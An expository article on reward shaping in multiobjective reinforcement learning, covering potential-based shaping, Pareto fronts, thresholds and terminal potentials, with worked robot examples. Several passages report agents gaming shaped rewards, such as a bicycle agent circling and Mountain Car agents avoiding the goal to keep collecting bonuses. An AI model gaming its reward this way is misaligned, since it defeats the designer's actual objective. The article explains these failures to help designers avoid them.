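# Reward shaping to encode prior knowledge and preferences in multiobjective reinforcement learning

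## Agents with several objectives and the rewards added to guide them

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Reward shaping means adding a designer's extra reward to the one the environment gives. Designers mostly do this to speed up learning, and sometimes to change what the agent learns to do. In multiobjective reinforcement learning, the environment gives several rewards at once, one for each thing the designer cares about. Adding a reward then raises questions that don't arise with a single objective, such as which of the rewards it should be added to and whether it disturbs the trade-off between them.

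### One objective

A delivery robot moves around a floor of six squares, arranged in two rows of three. It starts in the bottom left square, its goal is the bottom right one, and a puddle covers the square between them. Each square is a *state*, a description of the situation complete enough to choose the next move from. The *actions* are moves up, down, left and right. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state. The states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards together make up a Markov decision process.

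Suppose the robot gets 10 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode, and 0 for every other move. Its *return* is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, the two-move route through the puddle returns 0.9 × 10 = 9. The four-move route along the top row returns 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29.

The *Q-value* Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. At the start square, moving right has a Q-value of 9 and moving up has one of 7.29, so a robot that knew both numbers would go right. It doesn't know them at first. Q-learning, one of the most common algorithms in the field, begins with a guess (often zero everywhere) and corrects it after every move:

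Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The new state is s′, the maximum runs over the actions available there, and the learning rate α sets how far each correction goes.

### Several objectives

Suppose the designer also wants to keep the robot dry. The environment now returns a *vector reward*, which has one number for each objective. The first is the delivery reward from before, and the second is −1 for entering the puddle and 0 otherwise. Returns and Q-values become vectors too.

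| Route | Delivery | Dryness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right through the puddle | 9 | −1 |
| Around by the top row | 7.29 | 0 |
| Up, back down, then through the puddle | 7.29 | −0.81 |

The top-row route is as good as the last route on delivery and better on dryness. A policy *Pareto-dominates* another when it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one, so the top-row route dominates the last. Neither of the first two routes dominates the other, since each is better on one objective. They make up the *Pareto front*, the outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse.

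Somebody still has to choose, usually by *scalarisation*, which turns the vector into one number, most often a weighted sum. Give delivery a weight w and dryness 1 − w. The puddle route then scores 9w − (1 − w) and the top-row route scores 7.29w, so the robot should take the puddle route once w passes about 0.37. A designer who wants to see the whole front can train the agent many times with different weights and collect the results.

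That procedure can miss good routes. Suppose the floor also had a ramp that reached the goal in three moves, through shallower water with a penalty of 0.7 on the first move. Its outcome is (8.1, −0.7), and neither of the other good routes dominates it. But the ramp beats the top-row route only if w is above 0.46, and the puddle route only if w is below 0.25, so no weight selects it. On a plot of delivery against dryness, the ramp sits inside the straight line that joins its two neighbours, in a dent in the front. Maximising a weighted sum amounts to pushing a straight line outwards until it touches the last outcome, so the line never touches an outcome in a dent. Mannion, Devlin and colleagues (2017), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, call it a fundamental limitation of weighted sums that they find only solutions in the convex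 regions of the front, where it bulges outwards.

The loss can be large. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (multiobjective reinforcement learning), tested this on Deep Sea Treasure, a standard problem in which a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the number of steps needed to reach it. Their version has a concave front of ten solutions. They trained Q-learning with eleven weight settings, and together these runs found two of the ten solutions, one at each end of the front. Pareto Q-learning, which learns many trade-offs in a single run without weights, found nine.

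The most common measure for comparing such sets of solutions is *hypervolume*, the size of the region of outcomes that a set dominates, measured from a fixed reference point. With the reference point (0, −2), the robot's puddle and top-row routes together dominate an area of 16.29, and adding the ramp increases it only to 16.53. A set can therefore lack solutions and still score close to the full front. In Shah and Jeewa's experiment, the two end solutions alone scored 777.66, which is 97 per cent of the true front's 801.84, even though they left out eight of its ten solutions.

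*Thresholded lexicographic ordering* is another way to choose a policy, which first brings one objective up to a set level and then maximises another. It compares policies by min(V₁, C) and breaks ties by V₂, where V₁ and V₂ are the policies' returns on the two objectives and C is the threshold on the first. With a threshold of 8 on delivery, the top-row route falls short at 7.29. The puddle route and the ramp both reach the threshold, and delivery beyond 8 doesn't count, so they tie. The rule then picks the ramp because it is drier, although no weighted sum could pick it.

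Thresholds add a complication when outcomes are random. In *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) distinguish between applying a scoring rule to a policy's average outcome over many episodes and applying it to each episode, then averaging the scores. The two methods agree for a weighted sum but may differ for a threshold. Suppose a door on the short route is open half the time, so the robot's delivery return is 9 on some days and 7.29 on others. Its average return of about 8.15 meets a threshold of 8, but its daily return falls below 8 on about half the days.

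### Adding a reward

In the six-square world, a robot moving at random soon reaches the goal. On a floor of a hundred squares by a hundred, it could wander for many thousands of moves without receiving a reward, and until it receives one it has nothing to learn from. Even the first success teaches it little. With α at 0.5 and all Q-values at zero, a first trip through the puddle raises the Q-value of the final move to 5 and leaves that of the starting move at zero. A second trip raises the starting move's Q-value to 2.25. The effect of the reward spreads back one square per trip, at least in the plain form of the algorithm. Rewards that arrive this seldom are called *sparse*, and they are the main reason for shaping.

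The word comes from animal training. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, a set of university lecture slides, gives the example of teaching a dog to fetch slippers. A trainer who waits for the complete performance may never get to reward anything, so the trainer pays first for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up. An animal trainer keeps changing what earns the treat. Designers of software agents usually write the extra reward down once and add it to the environment's:

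R′ = R + F

R is the original reward, F is the shaping reward, and R′ is the reward the agent learns from. For the robot, F might give a small reward for each move to the right.

Shaping can go wrong because the agent maximises R′, whose best policy may differ from that of R. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) is the field's standard example. It trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. The shaping reward was given for riding towards the goal, but the agent was not penalised for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles, collecting reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal. Mannion and colleagues and Parr later described the reward as one for staying balanced. In either version, the agent gains a net reward from a loop that returns the bicycle to its starting point, and it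 can repeat the loop.

Even a small bonus can change the delivery robot's best policy. Suppose, ignoring dryness, that the robot receives a bonus of 3 for every move right and no penalty for moving left. Going straight to the goal now returns 3 + 0.9 × 13 = 14.7. Shuttling forever between the start and the puddle earns 3 on every second move, for a return of 3 / (1 − 0.81), or about 15.8. The best policy for R′ therefore never makes the delivery. A bonus of 2 would have been harmless here, so the designer could try to tune the size of F. But the safe size depends on the discount factor and the layout of the floor, and a designer who knew all of that would have little need for the agent to learn.

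More recent agents have the same problem. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes an experiment in Mountain Car, a test problem in which a car has to climb out of a valley to a flag. The environment gives a reward of −1 for every time step, and an episode ends at the flag or after 200 steps. The shaping reward increased with the car's distance from the valley floor, which was a sensible hint because the car has to get uphill. The agents ended up avoiding the flag, because reaching it would have ended the episode and, with it, the shaping rewards.

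In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced well-known bugs of this sort to shaping rewards that do not have the form F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where the potential function Φ gives each state a number. Under certain conditions, adding a reward of this form leaves the best policy unchanged.

### Knowledge and preference

Whether a designer should want the best policy unchanged depends on what F is for.

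Sometimes F encodes *knowledge* about how to reach a goal, such as "the goal is to the right." This should help the robot find the goal sooner without changing the goal itself. If the designer is mistaken and the goal is to the left, the robot should take longer to learn but still end up with the policy it would have learned without F.

At other times F encodes a *preference* about which outcomes are better, such as wanting the robot to stay dry or to avoid side effects, which are changes to the environment that the task did not require and the reward did not cover. If the reward so far covers only delivery, the robot goes through the puddle. A term meant to keep it dry has to change the best policy so that the robot goes round by the top row. A designer therefore wants a guarantee that the best policy stays the same when F encodes knowledge, but that guarantee is an obstacle when F encodes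 a preference.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how badly things can go when a reward function confuses means with ends. They distinguish terminal goals, wanted for themselves, from instrumental goals, wanted for what they lead to, and note that designers often reward both to speed up learning. Their example has three states. The agent usually has to wait a long time in a common state, where the reward is 0, before it can reach an instrumental state, where the reward is −1 per step. From there it can reach a terminal state with a large reward M, after which it returns to the common state. The right policy accepts the negative reward to reach M, then repeats the cycle.

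Now suppose the designer, knowing that the instrumental state is on the way to M, gives it a reward of M/20. If M is 20 and the wait is about 100 steps, an agent that keeps making the full trip earns roughly 0.2 per step under the designer's reward, while one that stays in the instrumental state earns 1. The agent therefore stays there, and by the true reward it gets −1 at every step, the worst average any policy in that world can produce. The designer was right that the instrumental state is valuable because of where it leads, but wrong to reward being there as an end in itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that in this example even slightly mixing instrumental and terminal value is enough to cause this failure, provided M is large and the wait long. They expect similar trouble wherever the agent can reach the goal only rarely and can stay in an intermediate state for as long as it likes,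 though they leave a general theorem to later work.

It can be hard to tell whether a reward term expresses an objective or was added to guide learning. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reviews 19 papers on self-driving cars and finds reward shaping in 13 of them with high confidence. Several penalise the car for drifting from the centre of its lane. This is reasonable as prior knowledge, since a car that stays near the centre quickly learns to stay on the road. But being centred is rarely a passenger's goal, and a car should leave the centre when it has to avoid an obstacle. One system was harder to classify because its learning algorithm received commands about which lane to occupy, so keeping to the lane was arguably its whole task. The reviewers still leaned towards calling the penalty shaping, because the commands did not require the car to be perfectly centred.

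*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) warns that a lane-centre reward, combined with the usual safety rewards, can leave a car trailing slowly behind other vehicles. It repeats a maxim for reward design, "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them." The survey still accepts shaping as useful until something better comes along, although the maxim, taken strictly, would rule out putting any knowledge into the reward. The maxim also gives designers a decent test of whether a reward term encodes knowledge or a preference. The term encodes knowledge if the agent could reach the same outcome while ignoring it and nobody would mind.

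The name "reward shaping" is also used more loosely. In *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) train a program to choose the examples that go into a language model's prompt, so that the model gives a new answer about one fact and keeps its old answers about neighbouring facts. The reward is 1 when the edit succeeds, minus a fixed penalty when a paraphrased question gets the wrong answer and another when a neighbouring fact changes. They call this "multi-objective reward shaping", but in the vocabulary above it is scalarisation, because a weighted sum turns the task's three objectives into one number. The algebra doesn't distinguish the two uses, since the penalties could be written as F, but the numbers come from different sources. Wang and colleagues' penalties are the task's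 own objectives, measured and weighted. Reward shaping in the narrower sense, the one meant from here on, takes the reward or rewards that an environment already supplies and adds a term written by the designer.

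## What a potential-based reward can and cannot change

In potential-based reward shaping, the extra reward for each move is the discounted change in the potential function Φ, which the designer sets higher for more favourable states:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng and colleagues proved that the shaped reward R + F has the same optimal policies as R alone. This holds for any Φ the designer chooses, even a misleading one.

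They also proved a partial converse. If the designer knows nothing about how the environment works, no other form of F is certain to preserve the best policies, apart from trivial changes such as doubling every reward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) notes that people sometimes take this to mean that all useful shaping must be potential-based, which is more than the theorem states. Another form can still preserve the best policies in a particular environment. For example, a bonus of 2 for each move right did so on the delivery robot's floor. Other forms can also be safe under extra conditions, as in Generalized Reward Matching, a later method that takes back every bonus in full before the episode ends.

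### Why the shaping rewards cancel

Give the delivery robot's floor a potential that rises towards the right: 2 for both squares in the left column, 4 for both in the middle column, 6 for the top right square and 0 for the goal. With γ at 0.9, moving from the start into the puddle earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × 4 − 2 = 1.6. Moving back earns 0.9 × 2 − 4 = −2.2. Three ways of behaving then have these returns, leaving dryness aside:

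| Behaviour | From R | From F | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right through the puddle | 9 | −2 | 7 |
| Around by the top row | 7.29 | −2 | 5.29 |
| Shuttling forever between start and puddle | 0 | −2 | −2 |

The shaping rewards add up to −2 every time, the negative of the start square's potential. Shuttling ranks last here, although it was the best policy when the robot got a flat bonus of 3 for each move right.

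To see why, let s₀, s₁, …, s_H be the states the agent passes through in H moves. The agent discounts each shaping reward like any other reward, so the total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … + γ^(H−1)[γΦ(s_H) − Φ(s_(H−1))]

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁). The second also contributes γ²Φ(s₂), which the third cancels, and so on down the line. Every state between the first and the last drops out, and the sum "telescopes" to

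γ^H Φ(s_H) − Φ(s₀)

If the episode never ends, the term γ^H Φ(s_H) shrinks to zero, as long as γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. This leaves only −Φ(s₀), which the agent can't change because it doesn't choose where it starts.

A single move can still earn a positive shaping reward, even on a loop. Bahrpeyma notes that descriptions of the theorem sometimes get this wrong. The robot gains 1.6 each time it enters the puddle from the start, but it can't make a net gain over the whole loop.

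The cancellation requires the γ in F to be the agent's own discount factor. Suppose the designer leaves it out and writes F = Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Arriving in a state at step t then adds γ^(t−1)Φ(s), while leaving it subtracts only γ^t Φ(s). The agent keeps the difference as a small reward for spending time in high-potential states. If all the robot's potentials are multiplied by four and F omits γ, the puddle route returns 2.6 in total, the top-row route about 3.5, and shuttling forever about 4.2, so the best policy never makes the delivery. Restoring γ makes the puddle route best again, even with the larger potentials.

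This mistake is easy to make when another person or a language model writes the reward. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that shaping rewards written by language models are not guaranteed to preserve the best policy, because nothing forces them to be potential-based or to include the discount correction. Bonuses given at every step are the most worrying, since they can make it worthwhile for the agent to delay the end of an episode. A one-time bonus for a milestone can't accumulate in this way, but it may still change which policy is best.

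### What happens to the Q-values

Agents usually choose actions by comparing Q-values, so it helps to see what shaping does to them. The optimal Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation, where E is the average over possible next states:

Q(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides. On the right, also add γΦ(s′) and take it away again inside the maximum, which changes nothing:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

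The reward on the right is now r + F, and the quantity Q − Φ appears on both sides. This is the Bellman equation of the shaped problem, so its solution gives the shaped Q-values:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

A potential-based reward shifts the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. The values of any fixed policy shift by that amount too, so a policy that falls 0.1 short of the best return under the shaped reward also falls 0.1 short under the original one. This matters in practice because training rarely reaches the exact optimum.

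Bahrpeyma describes a related result that Wiewiora published in 2003. It compares two Q-learning agents, one that receives shaping rewards and starts with all its Q-values at zero, and one that receives no shaping but starts with Q(s, a) = Φ(s). If both make the same moves, their Q-values for a state s always differ by exactly Φ(s). They also behave alike if adding a constant to every action's value doesn't affect how they choose actions. This condition holds when they pick the action with the highest value, but not when they compare values with a fixed threshold.

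The theorem is about which policies are best and doesn't predict how an agent will learn. This matters most for agents that estimate values with neural networks. Müller and Kudenko found in 2025 that adding a constant to Φ improved shaping for such agents, although it should make no difference in the idealised theory.

### Shaping each objective separately

With several objectives, the designer can give each one its own potential. If c labels the objective, its shaped reward is R_c + F_c, where F_c comes from a potential Φ_c. Mannion and colleagues apply the telescoping sum to each component of the vector reward. For an agent that acts forever, a policy with return V_c on objective c now has the return

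V′_c = V_c − Φ_c(s₀)

The subtracted amount can differ between objectives, but for a given objective it is the same for every policy, so it cancels when two policies are compared. If one policy was ahead by 1.71 on an objective before shaping, it is still ahead by 1.71 afterwards. Pareto dominance depends only on the signs of these differences, so the same policies make up the Pareto front.

For example, keep the robot's delivery potential of 2 at the start square and add a dryness potential of −0.5 there, with both potentials at zero at the goal:

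| Route | Delivery and dryness | After shaping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right through the puddle | (9, −1) | (7, −0.5) |
| By the ramp | (8.1, −0.7) | (6.1, −0.2) |
| Around by the top row | (7.29, 0) | (5.29, 0.5) |
| Up, back down, then through the puddle | (7.29, −0.81) | (5.29, −0.31) |

The top-row route still dominates the last one, and the other three routes still make up the front. On a plot, every outcome has moved 2 to the left and 0.5 upwards, so the set keeps its shape. The ramp is still in the dent, so a weighted sum still can't find it. In tests on Deep Sea Treasure, Mannion and colleagues found that weighted-sum Q-learning ended up with the same policies with and without shaping.

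The proof compares policies from a single start state. If the start state is random, each policy's average return shifts by the average of Φ_c over the possible starts, which is also the same for every policy. The argument still holds if the designer combines the objectives into a weighted sum before adding a single shaping term. It also extends to several agents learning together, although shaping may then affect which joint policy they settle on.

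Shaping can change the hypervolume even when the robot's behaviour stays the same, because it shifts the returns while the reference point stays fixed. With the reference point (0, −2), the puddle and top-row routes dominate an area of 16.29 before shaping and 15.79 after it. The experimenter should compute hypervolume from the original rewards or move the reference point by the same amounts as the returns. Moving it to (−2, −1.5) gives 16.29 again.

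### Episodes that end

Most training uses episodes that end after a finite number of steps, H. The shaping rewards then add up to γ^H Φ(s_H) − Φ(s₀), and the first term may not be small. That term depends on the final state and the episode's length, both of which depend on the policy.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example in which a potential-based reward changes the best policy. From a state with potential 0, the agent can move to one goal for a reward of 0 or to another for a reward of 100, and either move ends the episode. The first goal has a potential of 1,000 and the second has a potential of 10. After shaping, the rewards become 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ. The first goal therefore gives the higher reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, which covers practically every discount factor in use.

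Omitting the shaping reward on the final move does not fix this problem. Grześ, who had suggested it in earlier work, explains that the telescoping sum then stops one step sooner and leaves γ^(H−1)Φ(s_(H−1)), so the potentials of the states just before the goals can mislead the agent in the same way.

Setting the terminal potential, the value of Φ where the episode ends, to zero fixes this by removing the leftover term. In the two-goal example, the goals again give rewards of 0 and 100. In the robot's case, the last move out of the puddle earns 10 from the environment and −4 from shaping. This penalty for reaching the goal only cancels the shaping reward the robot had gained by approaching it. An agent that had been moving through ever lower potentials would instead get a positive correction at the end.

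A time limit also ends an episode, so setting the potential to zero only at the goal is not enough. Suppose the robot's episode stops after 200 moves, and the last move takes it into the top middle square. The square's potential has to be 0 for that move, but it can keep its usual value of 4 on all other visits.

Mannion and colleagues reached the zero-potential condition independently of Grześ and suggest a way to enforce it without listing every possible final state in advance. The designer adds an *absorbing state* with a potential of zero. When an episode would normally end, the agent makes one more move, into this state. The environment gives no reward for the move, but the agent still receives the shaping reward γ × 0 − Φ(s_H). Discounted to the start of the episode, this is −γ^H Φ(s_H), which cancels the leftover term. Every policy now finishes in the same state. Bahrpeyma adds that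 a program that learns its potential from data won't set the terminal potential to zero by itself, so the designer has to impose the condition.

Grześ shows that giving all the goals the same potential, even if it isn't zero, is safe when γ is 1 and every episode reaches a goal, because every policy then gains the same constant. It isn't safe in general when γ is below 1, since a goal potential of K adds γ^H K to the return, and this amount depends on the arrival time. If K were −12 in the robot's world, this term would reduce the puddle route's return by 0.81 × 12 = 9.72. The delivery is worth only 9, so the robot would do better never to arrive.

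A non-zero terminal potential is a mistake when the aim is to keep the optimal policy unchanged. But designers who want to penalise side effects can use one to make the final state of the environment affect the agent's total reward.

### Potentials that change or depend on the action

Designers sometimes revise a potential during training, for instance as they or the agent learn more about the task. The telescoping argument survives this if each state's potential has the same value when the agent arrives there as when it leaves. Devlin and Kudenko proved the result in 2012. With Φ_k for the potential in use at step k, the shaping reward becomes

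F = γΦ_(k+1)(s′) − Φ_k(s)

The pairing can break under experience replay, in which software stores past moves and trains on them again later. Bahrpeyma warns that if the program updates only the arrival term of a stored move to the latest potential, the arrival and departure terms no longer cancel and the guarantee is lost. Recomputing both terms with the latest potential restores the right form, but the agent then faces a slightly different shaped problem after every revision of the potential.

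A potential that depends on the action can change which action has the highest Q-value. If Φ(s, a) replaces Φ(s), the sum telescopes to −Φ(s₀, a₀) for an agent that acts forever, and the agent controls its first action a₀. Suppose the designer wants to hint at moving right from the robot's start square, and gives that action a potential of 3 and moving up a potential of 0. The Q-values for right and up change from 9 and 7.29 to shaped values Q′ of 6 and 7.29, so a robot that picks the highest one goes up, even though moving right is better and the hint favoured it. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) corrects this by having the agent choose the action with the highest Q′(s, a) + Φ(s, a), which restores the values to 9 and 7.29.

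Some attempts to widen the class of potentials have failed. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a 2015 method by Harutyunyan and colleagues for converting any reward that depends on the current state and action into a potential over states, actions and time. Behboudian and colleagues later showed that the conversion can change which policy is best. Their alternative gradually reduces the shaping rewards to zero by the end of training, so that they no longer distort the policy.

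### Choosing by a threshold

So far, the agent has chosen actions by a single number or a weighted sum. With several objectives, the shaped Q-values are the vector Q(s, a) − Φ(s), and a weighted sum of them is

w · Q(s, a) − w · Φ(s)

The second term is the same for every action in the state, so it doesn't change their ranking. It can change the ranking under thresholded lexicographic ordering, which compares one of the values with a fixed threshold.

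Suppose an agent has two actions, with the task and safety values below. Its safety threshold is −2, and it takes the action with the higher task value among those that meet the threshold.

| Action | Task and safety | With a safety potential of −2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | (10, −3) | (10, −1) |
| b | (6, −1) | (6, 1) |

Without shaping, only b meets the safety threshold, so the agent chooses b. If the safety potential of this state is −2, shaping subtracts −2 from both safety values, which raises them by 2, and both actions meet the threshold. The agent then chooses a, although its real safety value of −3 is below the threshold.

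The error makes the agent most lenient where it should be most careful, because a designer would give dangerous states a low safety potential. Suppose γ is 1 and the agent moves from a state with a potential of 0 to a dangerous state with a potential of −2. It receives a shaping reward of −2 on entering and will get +2 back after leaving. Q-values count only future rewards, so the dangerous state's Q-values include the +2 but not the −2.

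A positive potential causes the opposite error. If we add an action c with values (8, −1.5), it is the right choice without shaping because it meets the threshold and has a higher task value than b. With a safety potential of 1, c's safety value becomes −2.5 and b's becomes −2. Only b still meets the threshold, so the agent unnecessarily gives up 2 units of task value.

Rules other than thresholds have this problem too. If an agent judges an action by the worse of its two values, it prefers (4, 6) to (5, 3). A potential of −3 on the second objective turns these into (4, 9) and (5, 6), so the agent now prefers the second action. Vamplew and colleagues warned in general terms that shaping may change the best policy when a non-linear rule is applied to the combined rewards, and that the agent may need to treat the shaping reward as a separate objective. They didn't work out the size of the error,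 which the telescoping sum gives exactly.

Suppose the threshold C applies to the safety return of the whole episode. At step t, let P be the discounted safety reward that the agent has received so far. If it now takes action a, the total it can expect is P + γ^t Q(s_t, a). Shaping changes both parts:

P′ = P + γ^t Φ(s_t) − Φ(s₀)

γ^t Q′(s_t, a) = γ^t Q(s_t, a) − γ^t Φ(s_t)

The first line is the telescoping sum over the t moves already made, and the second is the usual shift in Q-values. When the two lines are added, the potential of the current state cancels:

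P′ + γ^t Q′(s_t, a) = P + γ^t Q(s_t, a) − Φ(s₀)

The agent should therefore include the shaping reward it has already received in its total, and the designer should change the threshold from C to C − Φ(s₀). Each action then meets or misses the threshold as it would have without shaping.

To check this on the example, suppose γ is 1, the start state has a safety potential of 1, and no real safety penalty has occurred yet. The shaping reward so far is −2 − 1 = −3. Action a totals −3 − 1 = −4 and action b totals −3 + 1 = −2. The threshold moves from −2 to −3, so a fails, b passes and the agent chooses b.

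The agent can also get the same result by adding Φ(s) back to its shaped Q-values before it applies the threshold, which is the same correction used for action-dependent potentials. This is simpler if the potential function is still available when the agent acts. Counting received rewards is convenient for an agent that already keeps such a count, as many agents with non-linear rules must.

Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, use a small example to show why an agent may need to remember its past rewards. The agent's first move earns (4, 0) or (0, 4) at random, and both outcomes lead to the same state, where it can choose either reward again. The goal is to maximize the lower of the two totals. If the agent remembers its first reward, it can choose the other one and score 4 every time. If it sees only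 the current state, it repeats the first reward half the time and averages 2. The usual solution is an *augmented state*, which combines the environment's state with the discounted rewards received so far. *AETDICE* (2026) notes that this memory is redundant when the objectives are combined linearly, because the best policy then doesn't depend on past rewards.

Vamplew and Foale's main point is that an augmented state has a practical drawback. The agent must keep receiving rewards after training, but a robot in somebody's home may lack the sensors that measured them in the laboratory. They suggest training a model to predict the missing rewards. The shaping part needs no such model, because a designer can compute γ^t Φ(s_t) − Φ(s₀) from the time and the states.

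The repair makes a threshold agent act as it would without shaping, but that behavior may still be poor. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that earlier methods for such problems were heuristics without guarantees, because the Bellman equation doesn't apply to these problems. Some agents trained with these methods failed even to reach the goal. A designer whose shaped threshold agent misbehaves should therefore test it without shaping before blaming the potential.

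### When the rule applies to single steps

The repair assumes that the non-linear rule applies to a total, either the average return over many episodes or the return of each episode. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, also consider applying the rule to the reward at each step.

When a threshold applies to an average over episodes, the designer moves it by the average of Φ(s₀). When it applies to single episodes, the designer moves it by the potential of each episode's own start state, because the shaping rewards telescope within every episode. When it applies to single steps, no adjustment works, because applying the threshold at each step distorts the shaping rewards before they are summed, so they no longer cancel.

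Mertens and colleagues use the example of workers exposed to a toxic substance, where one large dose does more harm than several small ones. They score each day's dose with an S-shaped curve that stays close to 1 for small doses and drops steeply around 25 units. For one worker over two days, without discounting, doses of 28 and 10 score about 1.18 in total, and doses of 10 and 10 score about 2.00. Suppose a potential rises from 0 to 5 and falls back, adding a shaping reward of 5 on the first day and −5 on the second before the curve is applied. The scores become 1.72 and 1.99, and the gap between the plans shrinks from 0.82 to 0.27. If the plan with the 28-unit dose also had a productivity benefit worth 0.5, the shaping would make it the better choice.

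A designer can avoid this problem by applying the non-linear rule to the environment's rewards first and then adding the shaping reward. The agent then maximises an ordinary single reward plus a potential-based term, which the original theorem covers. The same order can work for rules that score a whole episode. *AETDICE* rewards each action by how much it changes the score of everything received so far, so that the rewards add up to the episode's final score. This turns the task into an ordinary single-objective problem over augmented states, to which a designer can safely add a potential-based term.

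### Conditions to check

A designer who wants shaping to leave the best policies unchanged should check the following:

- The shaping reward is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with the same γ that the agent uses for its returns, and Φ is bounded.
- Φ is zero wherever an episode stops, including at a time limit, or the episode ends with an extra move into an absorbing state with zero potential.
- If Φ changes during training, each state has the same potential on arrival as on departure, including in stored moves.
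- If Φ depends on the action, the agent adds Φ(s, a) back before it compares actions.
- All the policies under comparison face the same start state, or the same mix of start states.
- The agent's choice rule ignores a constant added to every action's value. If it doesn't, the agent adds Φ(s) back first, or it counts the shaping reward already received and uses a threshold moved by Φ(s₀).
- If a non-linear rule applies to each step's reward, the shaping term comes in after the rule.
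- Hypervolume and other scores with fixed reference points come from the environment's rewards alone.

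## Turning prior knowledge into a potential function

Any potential function that meets these conditions leaves the best policy unchanged, so the guarantee doesn't help a designer choose one. But the choice affects how long the agent takes to learn. A designer's knowledge may be a distance, a list of steps, a recording of an expert or a sentence in English, and the designer has to turn it into a number for each state.

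### Distance to a goal

The simplest potential is the negative distance to the goal. Suppose the delivery robot starts at the left end of a five-square corridor and its goal is at the right end, four moves away. It gets a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and 0 for every other move, and γ is 0.9. The potential is −4 at the start and rises by 1 with each square, reaching 0 at the goal.

Now suppose the designer is mistaken and thinks the goal is at the left end. The potentials are then 0, −1, −2 and −3 from left to right, and 0 at the real goal, because the episode ends there. The shaping rewards for moving right are:

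| Move | Distance to the real goal | Distance to the wrong end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1.3 | −0.9 |
| Second | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| Third | 1.1 | −0.7 |
| Fourth, into the goal | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Discounted total | 4.0 | 0 |

The trip also earns 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29 from the environment. A robot that stays in the start square forever collects a shaping total of 4 with the good potential and 0 with the misleading one, so delivering is better than staying by 7.29 in both cases. But the misleading potential penalizes each of the first three moves, and the robot recovers the loss only at the goal. Until it has made the whole trip, perhaps by chance, staying at the left end looks better.

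A distance potential requires the designer to know where the goal is and to have a distance measure that roughly matches travel time. Straight-line distance is a poor measure on a floor with long walls, since the robot may have to move away from the goal to get around one.

### Potentials as starting Q-values

Even the good potential rewards the robot for driving into the wall at the left end, where it stays in place and earns 0.9 × (−4) + 4 = 0.4. Suppose all its Q-values start at zero and it always takes the action with the highest one, apart from occasional random moves. If it hits the wall first, the Q-value of moving left rises above that of moving right, so it hits the wall again. With α at 0.5, the Q-value of moving left reaches 0.74 after four bumps. A first random move right would raise the Q-value of moving right only to 0.65, so the robot would still choose left the next time it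 reached the left end.

Wiewiora's result, that shaping acts like adding Φ to the starting Q-values, explains why this happens. If the shaped robot has Q-values Q and the unshaped one has Q + Φ, Q-learning corrects them after the same move in proportion to these two errors:

Shaped: r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Unshaped: r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

The two expressions are equal, so both robots make the same correction. The good potential therefore has the same effect as starting an unshaped robot with Q-values of −4 in the first square, −3 in the second and so on. These values are far too low, since even a robot that does nothing gets a return of 0. Whatever the robot tries first, even driving into the wall, turns out better than its Q-values predicted.

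The designer can fix this by adding 4 to every potential except the goal's, which has to stay at 0. The other squares now have potentials of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Hitting the wall earns 0, so the robot no longer gets a reward for standing still. The first move right earns 0.9, and every move left from a later square earns a negative reward. The last move earns 10 from the environment and −3 from shaping. The best policy is the same as before.

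Bahrpeyma cautions that Wiewiora's proof covers Q-learning with a table of values and extends to similar methods such as Sarsa, but not automatically to neural networks. The equivalence also fails when the potential changes during learning. Designers can still use it to judge a potential by asking whether Φ would make sensible starting values. If not, its scale or offset probably needs attention.

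### Scale and offset

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a rule for the offset. Let all Q-values start at Q₀, and let the environment give the same reward r for every ordinary step. The first time the agent tries an action, Q-learning compares r + F + γQ₀ with Q₀, so the action's value rises only if

r + F > (1 − γ)Q₀

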